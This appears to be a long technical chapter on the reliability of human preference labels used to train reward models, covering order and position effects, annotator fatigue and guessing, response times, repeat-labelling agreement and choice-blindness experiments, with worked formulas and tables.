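Another test is to show an annotator the same pair twice, once in each order, and count how often they choose the same position both times. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this test with 75 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared 15 pairs of answers in both orders. They opened System A's answer, then System B's, and chose the one that better fitted the question and a reference answer. The paper reports an order bias of 20%. This is either the share of pairs on which workers chose the first answer both times or the share on which they chose the second both times, whichever was larger.

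That sounds like a position effect, but someone flipping a coin would choose the first answer both times in 25% of pairs and the second answer both times in another 25%. Random error produces repeated choices of the same position, so the 20% doesn't show a position effect by itself. The useful comparison is between the two shares:

$$b=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{share choosing first both times}}{\text{share choosing second both times}}$$

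In the earlier example, annotators would choose the first response both times in 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% of cases and the second both times in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. Half the logarithm of their ratio is 0.32, the same *b* as before. The quality difference cancels out, so the formula also works for a mixture of easy and difficult pairs.

For people, Koo and colleagues give only the larger share. If the other share was also 20%, *b* was zero. If it was 10%, *b* was 0.35, slightly more than in the worked example. The formula also assumes that annotators decide afresh each time, whereas these workers saw both orders in one task and may have remembered their earlier answer. (AI judges have position effects too, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four of them chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, but this is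 not evidence about people.)

### When responses come one after the other

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared annotators who read responses with annotators who listened to them. The study used 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two responses, and a speech program read the responses aloud. The 94 annotators in the United States who remained after attention checks each either read or listened to 20 pairs, one response after the other, in counterbalanced order. They rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then picked a winner or called a tie.

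Annotators rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). The effect did not differ significantly between reading and listening. Broukhim and colleagues attribute it to sequential presentation in general rather than to audio. That is plausible, but no group saw both responses at once, so the experiment can't show that a side-by-side layout would remove the effect.

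An order effect of 2.6 points would rarely overturn a clear preference. When annotators picked a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for text and 20 for audio. When they called a tie, the average gap was 3.3 points for text and 3.9 for audio, only slightly larger than the order effect. The effect could matter more in datasets without a tie option, such as HelpSteer3-Preference.

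Readers and listeners both rated longer responses higher. The same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, perhaps because a listener can't see at a glance which response is longer. The responses were not edited to differ only in length, so their content may explain some of this effect.

The study also measured how reliable the ratings become as more annotators rate the same response. The measure, called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the annotators. It was 0.24 for one annotator reading text and 0.31 for one listening to audio. For an average over *k* annotators, it rises according to a standard formula:

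$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

| Annotators per response | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Broukhim and colleagues follow a convention that treats a reliability of 0.5 as moderate and 0.75 as good. By that standard, three or four annotators give moderate reliability, and about nine give good or nearly good reliability. The difference between text and audio was not statistically significant.

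Although each group was fairly consistent, the two groups agreed on the better response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Listening may not have caused all 47 disagreements, because two groups of nine readers would also disagree on some prompts, especially close ones. Agreement between readers and listeners was higher among pairs with larger gaps. But in a further analysis, the effect of listening varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. The winner changed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of those that stood alone. Preference labels collected on text may therefore not hold for a voice assistant.

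Counterbalancing can make agreement look worse than it is. If two annotators see a pair in opposite orders and both prefer response A, one records "first" and the other "second". Broukhim and colleagues computed one agreement measure on such labels and got 0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio, where 0 is chance. Researchers need to convert "first" and "second" back to the response each refers to before measuring agreement.

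### Stacked and side-by-side layouts

The largest position effect in recent data on AI responses comes from programmers at work. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that suggests two ways to continue the user's code, one above the other. Users press Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and the extension counts the choice as a vote. Although the order was random, users accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time.

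Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing the easier key by reflex. Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, so most choices were not instant. However, these users wanted to finish their code, not judge two models, and 6 seconds is enough time to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and accept it without looking at the other. Swapping the keys for half of the users would show how much of the effect came from the keystroke.

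If 86% of users choose the top suggestion, *b* is at least 1.8, the value that halved the margin in the example above. Copilot Arena's ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model with no position term. Because the order was random, omitting the term shouldn't favour any AI model, but it makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

A later study of the same votes, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), dealt with the problem differently. It kept only the votes for the second suggestion, on the grounds that anyone who chose it had probably looked at both. Whether this works depends on what caused the 86%:

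- Suppose 72% of users always take the top suggestion without comparing, and the rest compare fairly. The filter then leaves only fair comparisons, and a suggestion that deserves to win 63% of the time wins 63% of them.
- Suppose instead that every user compares both suggestions but leans towards the top one, with a *b* of 1.8. The better suggestion then wins 71% of the remaining votes, and its margin rises from 0.52 to 0.90.

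The filter also discards most of the votes and keeps only those in which the second suggestion won. An AI judge that always chose the second suggestion would score 100% on this data unless the researchers shuffled the order again.

Professional translators showed almost no position effect when they scored translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), they saw up to four Japanese translations of an English document at once, marked the errors in each one and scored it from 0 to 100. They could return to earlier screens to change their answers. The researchers had expected position to matter, but the distribution of scores was similar in every position.

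One likely reason for the contrast with Copilot Arena is that the translators had to inspect every translation before finishing, while the programmers could stop at the first acceptable suggestion. The two groups also differed in expertise, pay and task, so confirming this would take an experiment that varies only the inspection requirement.

The other translations on the screen had a small effect on ratings, with a translation scoring about 0.5 points lower when it appeared beside a stronger one. Developers who turn ratings into preference labels should therefore compare responses that annotators rated on the same screen, because responses on different screens were rated alongside different alternatives.

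### Carry-over from one item to the next

Annotators usually judge many items in a row, and one item can affect how they judge the next. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites earlier work that found similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

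All these examples involve scores for single texts, and comparisons may be less vulnerable. If an excellent pair makes an annotator harsher, they judge both responses in the next pair more harshly, and the difference between them stays the same. But a change in attention does not cancel out. An annotator who has just caught a false date may check the next pair's facts more carefully, which gives accuracy more weight.

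After seeing an obvious error in one pair, annotators may care more about accuracy in the next. To test for this, a researcher can show each annotator the pairs in a different random order. The researcher then adds a regression term that multiplies the difference in accuracy within the current pair by whether the previous pair contained an obvious error. A positive coefficient on that term means accuracy counts for more after an error.

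Annotators may also repeat or alternate positions, such as choosing the left response because they have just chosen the right one. Adding a term for the previous choice to the regression can detect this, but only if each annotator also has their own *b*. Otherwise, an annotator who consistently favors the left response will appear to be repeating their previous choice.

### The order and wording of questions

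Annotators often answer several questions about each item, and the order of the questions can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and in 39.3% when asked about it second.

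The order of questions matters for HelpSteer3-Preference because rating verbosity before choosing a response could make annotators think more about length when they choose. NVIDIA could test this by asking half the annotators to choose first and rate afterwards.

A question's wording and its place in the sequence can change how much annotators care about particular features. A position term can't capture these effects because they don't favour the first or second response. To test for an effect of wording, a researcher can randomly assign annotators to one of two versions of the question and estimate each feature's weight separately for each version. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of the time when the question is "Which response is better?" and 60% when it is "Which response is more thorough?" The weight on length then roughly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.41. Detecting a change of that size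 takes about 1,500 independent labels for each wording.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game instead of chat. Annotators first learned that each move loses a point, a coin earns one point, and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared short stretches of driving. In one stretch, the car might collect a coin while heading away from the destination, and in another it might take the best route but collect nothing. The first stretch has the better immediate score, but the second reflects better decisions.

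The researchers asked three groups of nine annotators different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices towards the immediate score by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them towards better decisions, but the shift was not statistically significant. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

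In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked which path annotators would "prefer to start with", hoping that they would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the annotators' choices shifted significantly towards the quality of the decisions. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before using it to collect labels.

Training had a stronger effect. Annotators who learned to calculate either the immediate score or the quality of the decisions, and practised with feedback, followed that rule much more closely than an untrained group. When trained annotators moved to a different game, only training on the immediate score still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate decision quality and then learning a new set of rules was too tiring.

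The two rules matter less for chat, where annotators usually compare single responses, not sequences of decisions. But the experiment shows that developers can change preference labels by training annotators, without changing what they judge. It also shows that following a rule more closely doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Annotators trained on the immediate score followed it more consistently, but an agent that learned from their choices played comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, because choices based only on immediate scores can fit several different reward functions equally well.

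## Testing for fatigue, haste and inattention

Training affects labels only while annotators keep applying it. An annotator on their hundredth pair of the day, or working with a timer running, may read less of each response or pick one without reading either. The resulting label looks like any other, so researchers have to look for carelessness in the records kept alongside the labels, or vary the conditions that might cause it.

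### Guessing on some of the pairs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe inattention with a single number, η (eta). An annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If a careful annotator would choose response A with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{label for A}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Suppose careful annotators would choose A 80% of the time, and η is 0.7. Careful labels for A make up 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total, and half of the 30% that are guesses add another 15%, so the dataset shows a 71% preference for A. The table shows how the same amount of guessing changes other preferences.

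| Careful annotators choosing A | Recorded share | True margin | Recorded margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Guesses split evenly between the two responses, so they shrink the preferred response's lead without reversing it. They distort clear preferences the most. If 30% of labels are guesses, a preference shared by every attentive annotator would appear as 85%, which caps the margin at 1.73 in log-odds. A reward model trained on these labels will score a terrible answer as only moderately worse than a good one.

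A developer who knows η can undo the shrinkage: (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.80. But the developer can't work out η from the labels alone, because fully careful annotators with a 71% preference would produce the same labels.

One way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to relabel 10 to 50 percent of a week's pairs.

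This many checks are needed because careful people also disagree on close pairs. If careful people choose the same response 80% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one with an η of 0.7 agrees 63% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart takes about 600 labels. On pairs so clear that careful people choose the same response 99% of the time, the rates are 98% and 84%, and about 25 labels are enough. Liu and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice, which doesn't require an expert.

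### When skipping favours one response

In the model, careless choices don't depend on the content of the responses. This assumption is wrong if annotators read the beginning of a long response and skip the end.

Suppose a long response contains a serious error in its last paragraph, and a short one contains no errors. The long response is chosen by 30% of annotators who read everything and 65% of those who stop before the error, because they see its extra detail but not the error. The table compares two kinds of carelessness, each affecting 60% of the labels.

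| What happens on 60% of the labels | Share choosing the long response | Its margin |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators read everything | 30% | −0.85 |
| Annotators guess | 42% | −0.32 |
| Annotators stop before the error | 51% | +0.04 |

Guessing narrows the short response's lead. Annotators who skip the long response's last paragraph miss the mistake in it and prefer the long response, so skipping causes systematic rather than random error. If that paragraph had contained a useful example instead of a mistake, skipping it would have hurt the long response.

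People skim long texts in similar work. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study of search results in which people spent about 10 seconds on 100-word documents and only about 25 seconds on 1,000-word ones.

To test whether annotators skip text, a researcher can make two versions of a response, one with an error near the beginning and one with the same error near the end, and compare each with the same rival response. If annotators reject the version with the late error less often, they may be missing the error, but an early error could also make a worse impression. The researcher can then require some annotators to answer a question about the last paragraph before they choose. If skipping caused the difference, the difference should be smaller among these annotators.

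### What to log

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each pair | Choices too fast for anyone to have read the responses | Whether a slow annotator was reading, or a quick choice was just easy |
| Place in the session | Change over the session, if the order of pairs is random | Whether fatigue, boredom or practice caused it |
| Runs of the same position | A habit of clicking one side | Random clicking |
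| Attention checks | Failure to notice obvious differences | Care taken over close pairs |

Annotation time is most useful when compared with the length of the text. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. Reading 1,000 words normally takes about four minutes, so the fastest annotator must have skimmed at least half of the pairs. Leaving out one fast annotator moved the overall win rate by no more than 1.9 points. The result therefore didn't depend on that person, but their labels may still have been careless, since removing someone who guesses may also change the total very little.

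Timing reading and choosing separately also helps. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, hid the answer options until the annotator clicked a button. They recorded when the annotator started reading, clicked the button and chose. Annotators comparing search results averaged 34 seconds per pair, with less than 2 seconds between clicking the button and choosing. Total time therefore mostly reflects reading, although annotators may decide while they read.

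Attention checks are pairs with an obvious answer. In their comparison of reading and listening, Broukhim and colleagues began each session with one coherent response and one nonsensical one, and excluded the 5 of 53 readers and 7 of 53 listeners who chose the nonsensical one. Someone clicking at random passes such a check half the time, so if those 12 people were guessing, about as many guessers probably passed. An annotator with an η of 0.7 fails a single check only 15% of the time, but 80% of such annotators would fail at least one of ten checks spread across the session. About 10% of annotators who get each check right 99% of the time would also fail at least one, so a single failure is weak grounds for removing someone.

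Developers should report failed attention checks separately from other problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 preference judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. That combined total doesn't show how many judgments were removed because of inattention.

Runs of consecutive choices on the same side are easy to overinterpret. When the order of the responses is random, a careful annotator's choices fall on the left and right like coin tosses, so about four in five sequences of 200 labels will contain a run of seven or more. Random clicking produces the same pattern. Only much longer runs are informative, and they reveal a habit of choosing one side.

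### Whether labels get worse with time

Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over a session of 20 pairs. Readers spent an average of 79 seconds on a pair, or about 26 minutes in total, and became roughly 16% faster with every six pairs. Because ratings stayed stable as speed rose, Broukhim and colleagues conclude that readers became more efficient rather than less careful. However, stable average ratings only show that readers didn't become harsher or more generous. If readers had begun to guess, their ratings could have become noisier without changing the average.

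Agreement fell sharply in a much longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches.

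Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that two of the three annotators were working on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and randomly shuffling those labels would give an average run of 1.6. A batch split 5%, 45% and 50% would give 1.8 even if the annotators were paying attention.

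Speed didn't explain the fall in agreement either. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the annotators sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off. Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the annotators labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

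The student annotators spread the later batches over more days as coursework and exams approached, so the effects of fatigue, outside pressure and the passage of time are hard to separate. The annotators couldn't see one another's labels, but those who labelled the same tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together, and the timestamps don't record whether they talked.

There is little direct evidence on preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked quality over long preference-labelling sessions and reported a smaller decline with its own format than with a simple choice between two responses. Only five annotators used each format, so differences between the annotators could explain the result.

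A better test gives each annotator the same pairs in a different random order and compares early labels with late ones. If η falls from 0.9 to 0.7 over a session, the recorded rate for an 80% preference falls from 77% to 71%. Detecting that change takes about 840 early labels and 840 late ones.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) limited participants to 60 evaluations per session to prevent fatigue. It also balanced the order of the models' answers so that any remaining fatigue would affect all models equally. This keeps the comparison fair, but tired participants can still add noise to it.

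### Response time and preference strength

In psychological experiments, people often choose faster when they have a stronger preference. If annotators did the same, developers could learn from response times how large each margin should be, without asking them another question.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *ResponseRank*. The method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger margins. It compares times only within groups, such as labels by the same annotator, so that people who are always quick don't appear to have stronger preferences. With simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data.

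On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, the reward model trained with real response times performed poorly, and Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength there. When they instead sorted pairs by how well the four annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher than the standard model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The training method can therefore work on real labels when the signal is good. Using the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" verdicts added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

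Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra questions in MultiPref, which asked annotators to rate separate qualities and justify their choices, may have obscured the signal in the response times. Response times from a simpler task might be more informative.

A fast label can come from a clear preference or from a careless annotator. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that, in a task linking names to database entries, people who took longer gave better answers on some items and worse answers on others. Deleting the fastest labels could therefore remove the clearest preferences and leave mostly close calls. It is safer to remove only labels made too quickly for anyone to have read the text.

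### Experiments with time limits

Establishing how haste affects annotators' choices requires an experiment that randomly assigns different time limits. Response times alone aren't enough, because annotators usually set their own pace. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that time pressure makes annotators rely on superficial features, but it offers no measurements of this effect.

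The closest experiments tested time limits on tasks other than comparing AI responses. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) raised a 60-second limit to 90 seconds for some questions, and accuracy improved most when people had only the passage to read. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long people could look at images before classifying them. Participants remained accurate and seemed to prefer shorter limits. But people can take in an image at a glance, so this result is weak evidence about how time limits affect comparisons of two long responses.

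An experiment on preference labels could randomly assign annotators a short or a generous time limit and show both groups some response pairs edited to differ only in accuracy and others edited to differ only in length. Suppose annotators with the generous limit choose the accurate response 80% of the time and the longer response 60% of the time. If haste makes the other group guess at random on 30% of pairs, their figures should be 71% and 57%. If they instead choose the accurate response 71% of the time but the longer one 65% of the time, guessing can't explain the difference, and they are probably using length as a shortcut. Comparing early and late labels in a session would test for fatigue in the same way.

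### Strain that many annotators share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change what annotators prefer, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional comfort. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from annotators under stress, and stress raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the share of labels favouring it rises by *f*δ. If *f* is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which adds 0.12 to the log-odds margin.

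More labels collected under the same conditions won't remove this shift. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent annotators.

These figures are illustrations. The paper presents a hypothesis and proposes an audit to test it, but has no direct data on whether strain changes preference labels. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material. The audit would track session length, breaks and each annotator's recent exposure to distressing prompts, then look for changes in their preferences. Stable preferences, after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test needs records that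 only the companies and their vendors hold.

### Deadlines and pay in commercial work

Annotators' reports show that time pressure is common, though they often cover several kinds of data work. In September 2025, The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* described contractors paid $16 to $21 an hour through GlobalLogic to rate and moderate the output of Google's AI models. One contractor had dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each. Two years earlier, Bloomberg saw instructions for contractors working on Bard, Gemini's predecessor. A passage quoted by OSnews mentions deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer.

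In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former contractor whose work included reviewing AI output, describes timed tasks, performance scores based on speed, and software that gave the work to someone else when time ran out. In a survey of 160 US data workers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found that more than half of those given an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work.

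The survey's respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while waiting for tasks. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed a much higher median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, but its listings include specialist roles, and an advertised rate doesn't show what people earn over a week with unpaid gaps.

Some companies pay by the task, as the annotation platform Mindrift did in 2025 for each task completed accurately, according to the Pulitzer Center. At $2 a pair, for example, an annotator who takes six minutes earns $20 an hour, and one who takes three minutes earns $40. Whether that encourages carelessness depends on how well the company can detect it. None of these reports compares preference labels made under different deadlines or pay schemes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

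Liu and colleagues mathematically compared a single bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to an annotator's score on checked labels. As the number of checked labels grows, proportional pay more quickly approaches the best result the company could achieve if it could directly observe how careful each annotator was.

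## Checking whether the same annotator would choose the same way again

An annotator who reads carefully and has plenty of time may still choose differently a week later. A researcher can check this by showing the annotator the same pairs of responses again after a delay and measuring how often the choices match. This rate is called test–retest agreement.

Researchers seldom measure whether an annotator would make the same choice again. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of language-processing research, found that papers rarely report this consistency, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) found it missing from the human annotations in existing benchmarks. Outsiders usually can't work it out afterwards either, because preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice but, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, don't reliably identify the annotator.

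### How to run a repeat test

The main difficulty is that annotators may remember their earlier choices. Suppose annotators who had forgotten a pair would repeat their choice 68% of the time. If they remember and copy 30% of their earlier choices, measured agreement rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 78%, although their preferences are no more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, preferably with the repeat in a later session, and waiting one to two weeks for research-grade data. However, annotators may learn something or change their minds during a long gap.

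The second showing should sometimes reverse the order of the responses. Otherwise, an annotator who always clicks on the left will agree with themselves perfectly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order after a substantial delay and found that every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Changing a rating by one point also matters less than reversing a preference label.

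Asking annotators to label some items twice costs little. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who chooses at random. A random chooser has a 6% chance of matching their earlier choices on 14 or more of 20 repeats, while someone whose true agreement rate is 80% has a 91% chance. Twenty repeats are too few to rank annotators, because each person's measured agreement rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

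Liu and colleagues recommend repeats over expert checks for monitoring attention, assuming that a careful annotator will rarely disagree with their own earlier choice. Under this assumption, they calculate that repeats have the greatest advantage when opinion is evenly split.

### What a three-day retest found

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly tests whether annotators make the same choice again. Annotators compared two answers to questions taken from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the annotator's life and tastes, and the other without them. Three days later, ten annotators judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

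| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41–75% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57–77% |

Annotators could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may be moves to a tie rather than reversals. Strong preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap could be due to chance. The intervals also treat the comparisons as independent, although only ten people made them. The researchers nevertheless left out the "slightly better" pairs and used the remaining 291 to train and test their reward model.

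If inattention explained all the changed choices, annotators would have to guess on 40% of labels under the guessing model from the previous section. Both labels would then be careful in 36% of pairs, and half of the other 64% would match by luck, so 68% of pairs would match in total. That is a lot of guessing for people judging answers to their own questions, so careful annotators probably changed some of their choices too.

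The paper describes its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% agreement on strong preferences. However, repeating a choice can be harder than predicting one, because random error can affect both of the annotator's choices. Suppose an annotator has an 85% chance of choosing their favourite each time. They make the same choice twice in only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, but a reward model that always picks the favourite is right 85% of the time. If annotators are instead certain about 48% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also repeat 74% of their choices, but no reward model can predict more than 74%. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 74% and 85%, so the reward model may have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

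### Why consistency is not accuracy

An annotator who always chooses the longer response will pass any repeat test. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than people when both annotated the sections of 50 research papers twice, but warns that a model can repeat the same systematic bias every time.

Annotators can also be consistent and still disagree with one another. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 14 university students to compare English translations of German sentences, and showed 100 of the 400 pairs twice. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, the students' agreement with themselves averaged 0.51, and their agreement with one another was 0.24.

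Keeping only the five most self-consistent students raised agreement between students to 0.39, which suggests that some of the original disagreement probably came from unstable judgements. But these five agreed with themselves at 0.73, so much of the remaining disagreement looks like stable differences in how they judged translations.

The choice of items to repeat affects the result. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and earlier scores. But the 250 texts included many on which the two had originally differed by more than 50 points. First scores on such texts are more likely to include mistakes, so the second scores would move closer together even if nobody's judgement had improved. Choosing the repeated items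 at random avoids this problem.

### Reasons for a choice the annotator didn't make

Developers could also ask annotators why they chose a response. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much the answers depend on what is on the screen. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which the psychologists Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

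Wu recruited 50 annotators on Prolific. Each saw 20 pairs of AI responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, side by side, and chose the better response from each pair. For half of the pairs, another page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the response the annotator had rejected.

Annotators reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Language models then sorted the written reasons by which response they described, and Wu checked the results by hand:

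| What the annotator wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A reason that fits the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| A reason too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 9.0% |

In one case, an annotator chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

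In about a fifth of swaps, annotators gave a reason that almost certainly didn't cause their choice, because it described the response they had rejected. The reasons for unreported swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. In ordinary annotation, the chosen response stays on the screen, so a reason made up afterwards would fit that response and nobody would have grounds to doubt it.

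The unreported swaps don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. To report one, an annotator had to remember the wording of a response they had just read, with no second response for comparison, and then doubt what the website told them. People can forget the wording of an answer they had good reason to prefer. In 34.5% of swaps, annotators still described a merit of their original choice. Some may also have noticed swaps without reporting them, since nine annotators who reported none during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

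The 91% also doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. Annotators made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses. Wu measured the effect of wrong labels on reward models in a separate experiment. To test whether the first choices were arbitrary, researchers would have to show the same annotators both responses again without saying which one they had chosen. Arbitrary choices would match the first ones about half the time. Wu leaves this retest for future work.

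Annotators' general statements about what they value are also a poor guide, as the PRISM ratings showed. Reasons are more useful when someone can check them, so developers could ask annotators to mark the passage that decided their choice or to name the error in the other response. The marked passage still might not have caused the choice, but if the named error isn't in the response, developers know there is a problem with the label.

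### Tracking what annotators read

Reading behaviour offers evidence that doesn't depend on annotators' explanations. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset of how annotators read 1,000 prompts and response pairs from HH-RLHF. The text was blurred, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and the software recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed. Three annotators judged each pair, and 300 took part in all.

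Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. The order is consistent with that interpretation, but also with annotators choosing whichever response they happened to read last.

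Annotators skipped words most often near the end of a response, especially in rejected responses, where they skipped an average of 22 words compared with 16 in chosen ones. They may have stopped reading a response because they had already rejected it, or they may have rejected it without seeing a useful ending.

Several reading habits were related to agreement:

| Behaviour | When annotators agreed | When they disagreed |
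|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the responses | Less common | More common |
| Average reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Average share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The first two rows seem to conflict, since going back and forth involves re-reading. Annotators may re-read once to confirm a clear preference but move repeatedly between responses when they can't decide. Close pairs would then cause both the back-and-forth reading and the disagreement. If so, asking annotators to re-read more wouldn't make them agree. Requiring a second reading for a random half of the pairs could test this.

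Annotators read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed or disagreed, but annotators who all miss the same error late in a response can still agree on the wrong response. An annotator who skips the same paragraph both times will also pass a repeat test.

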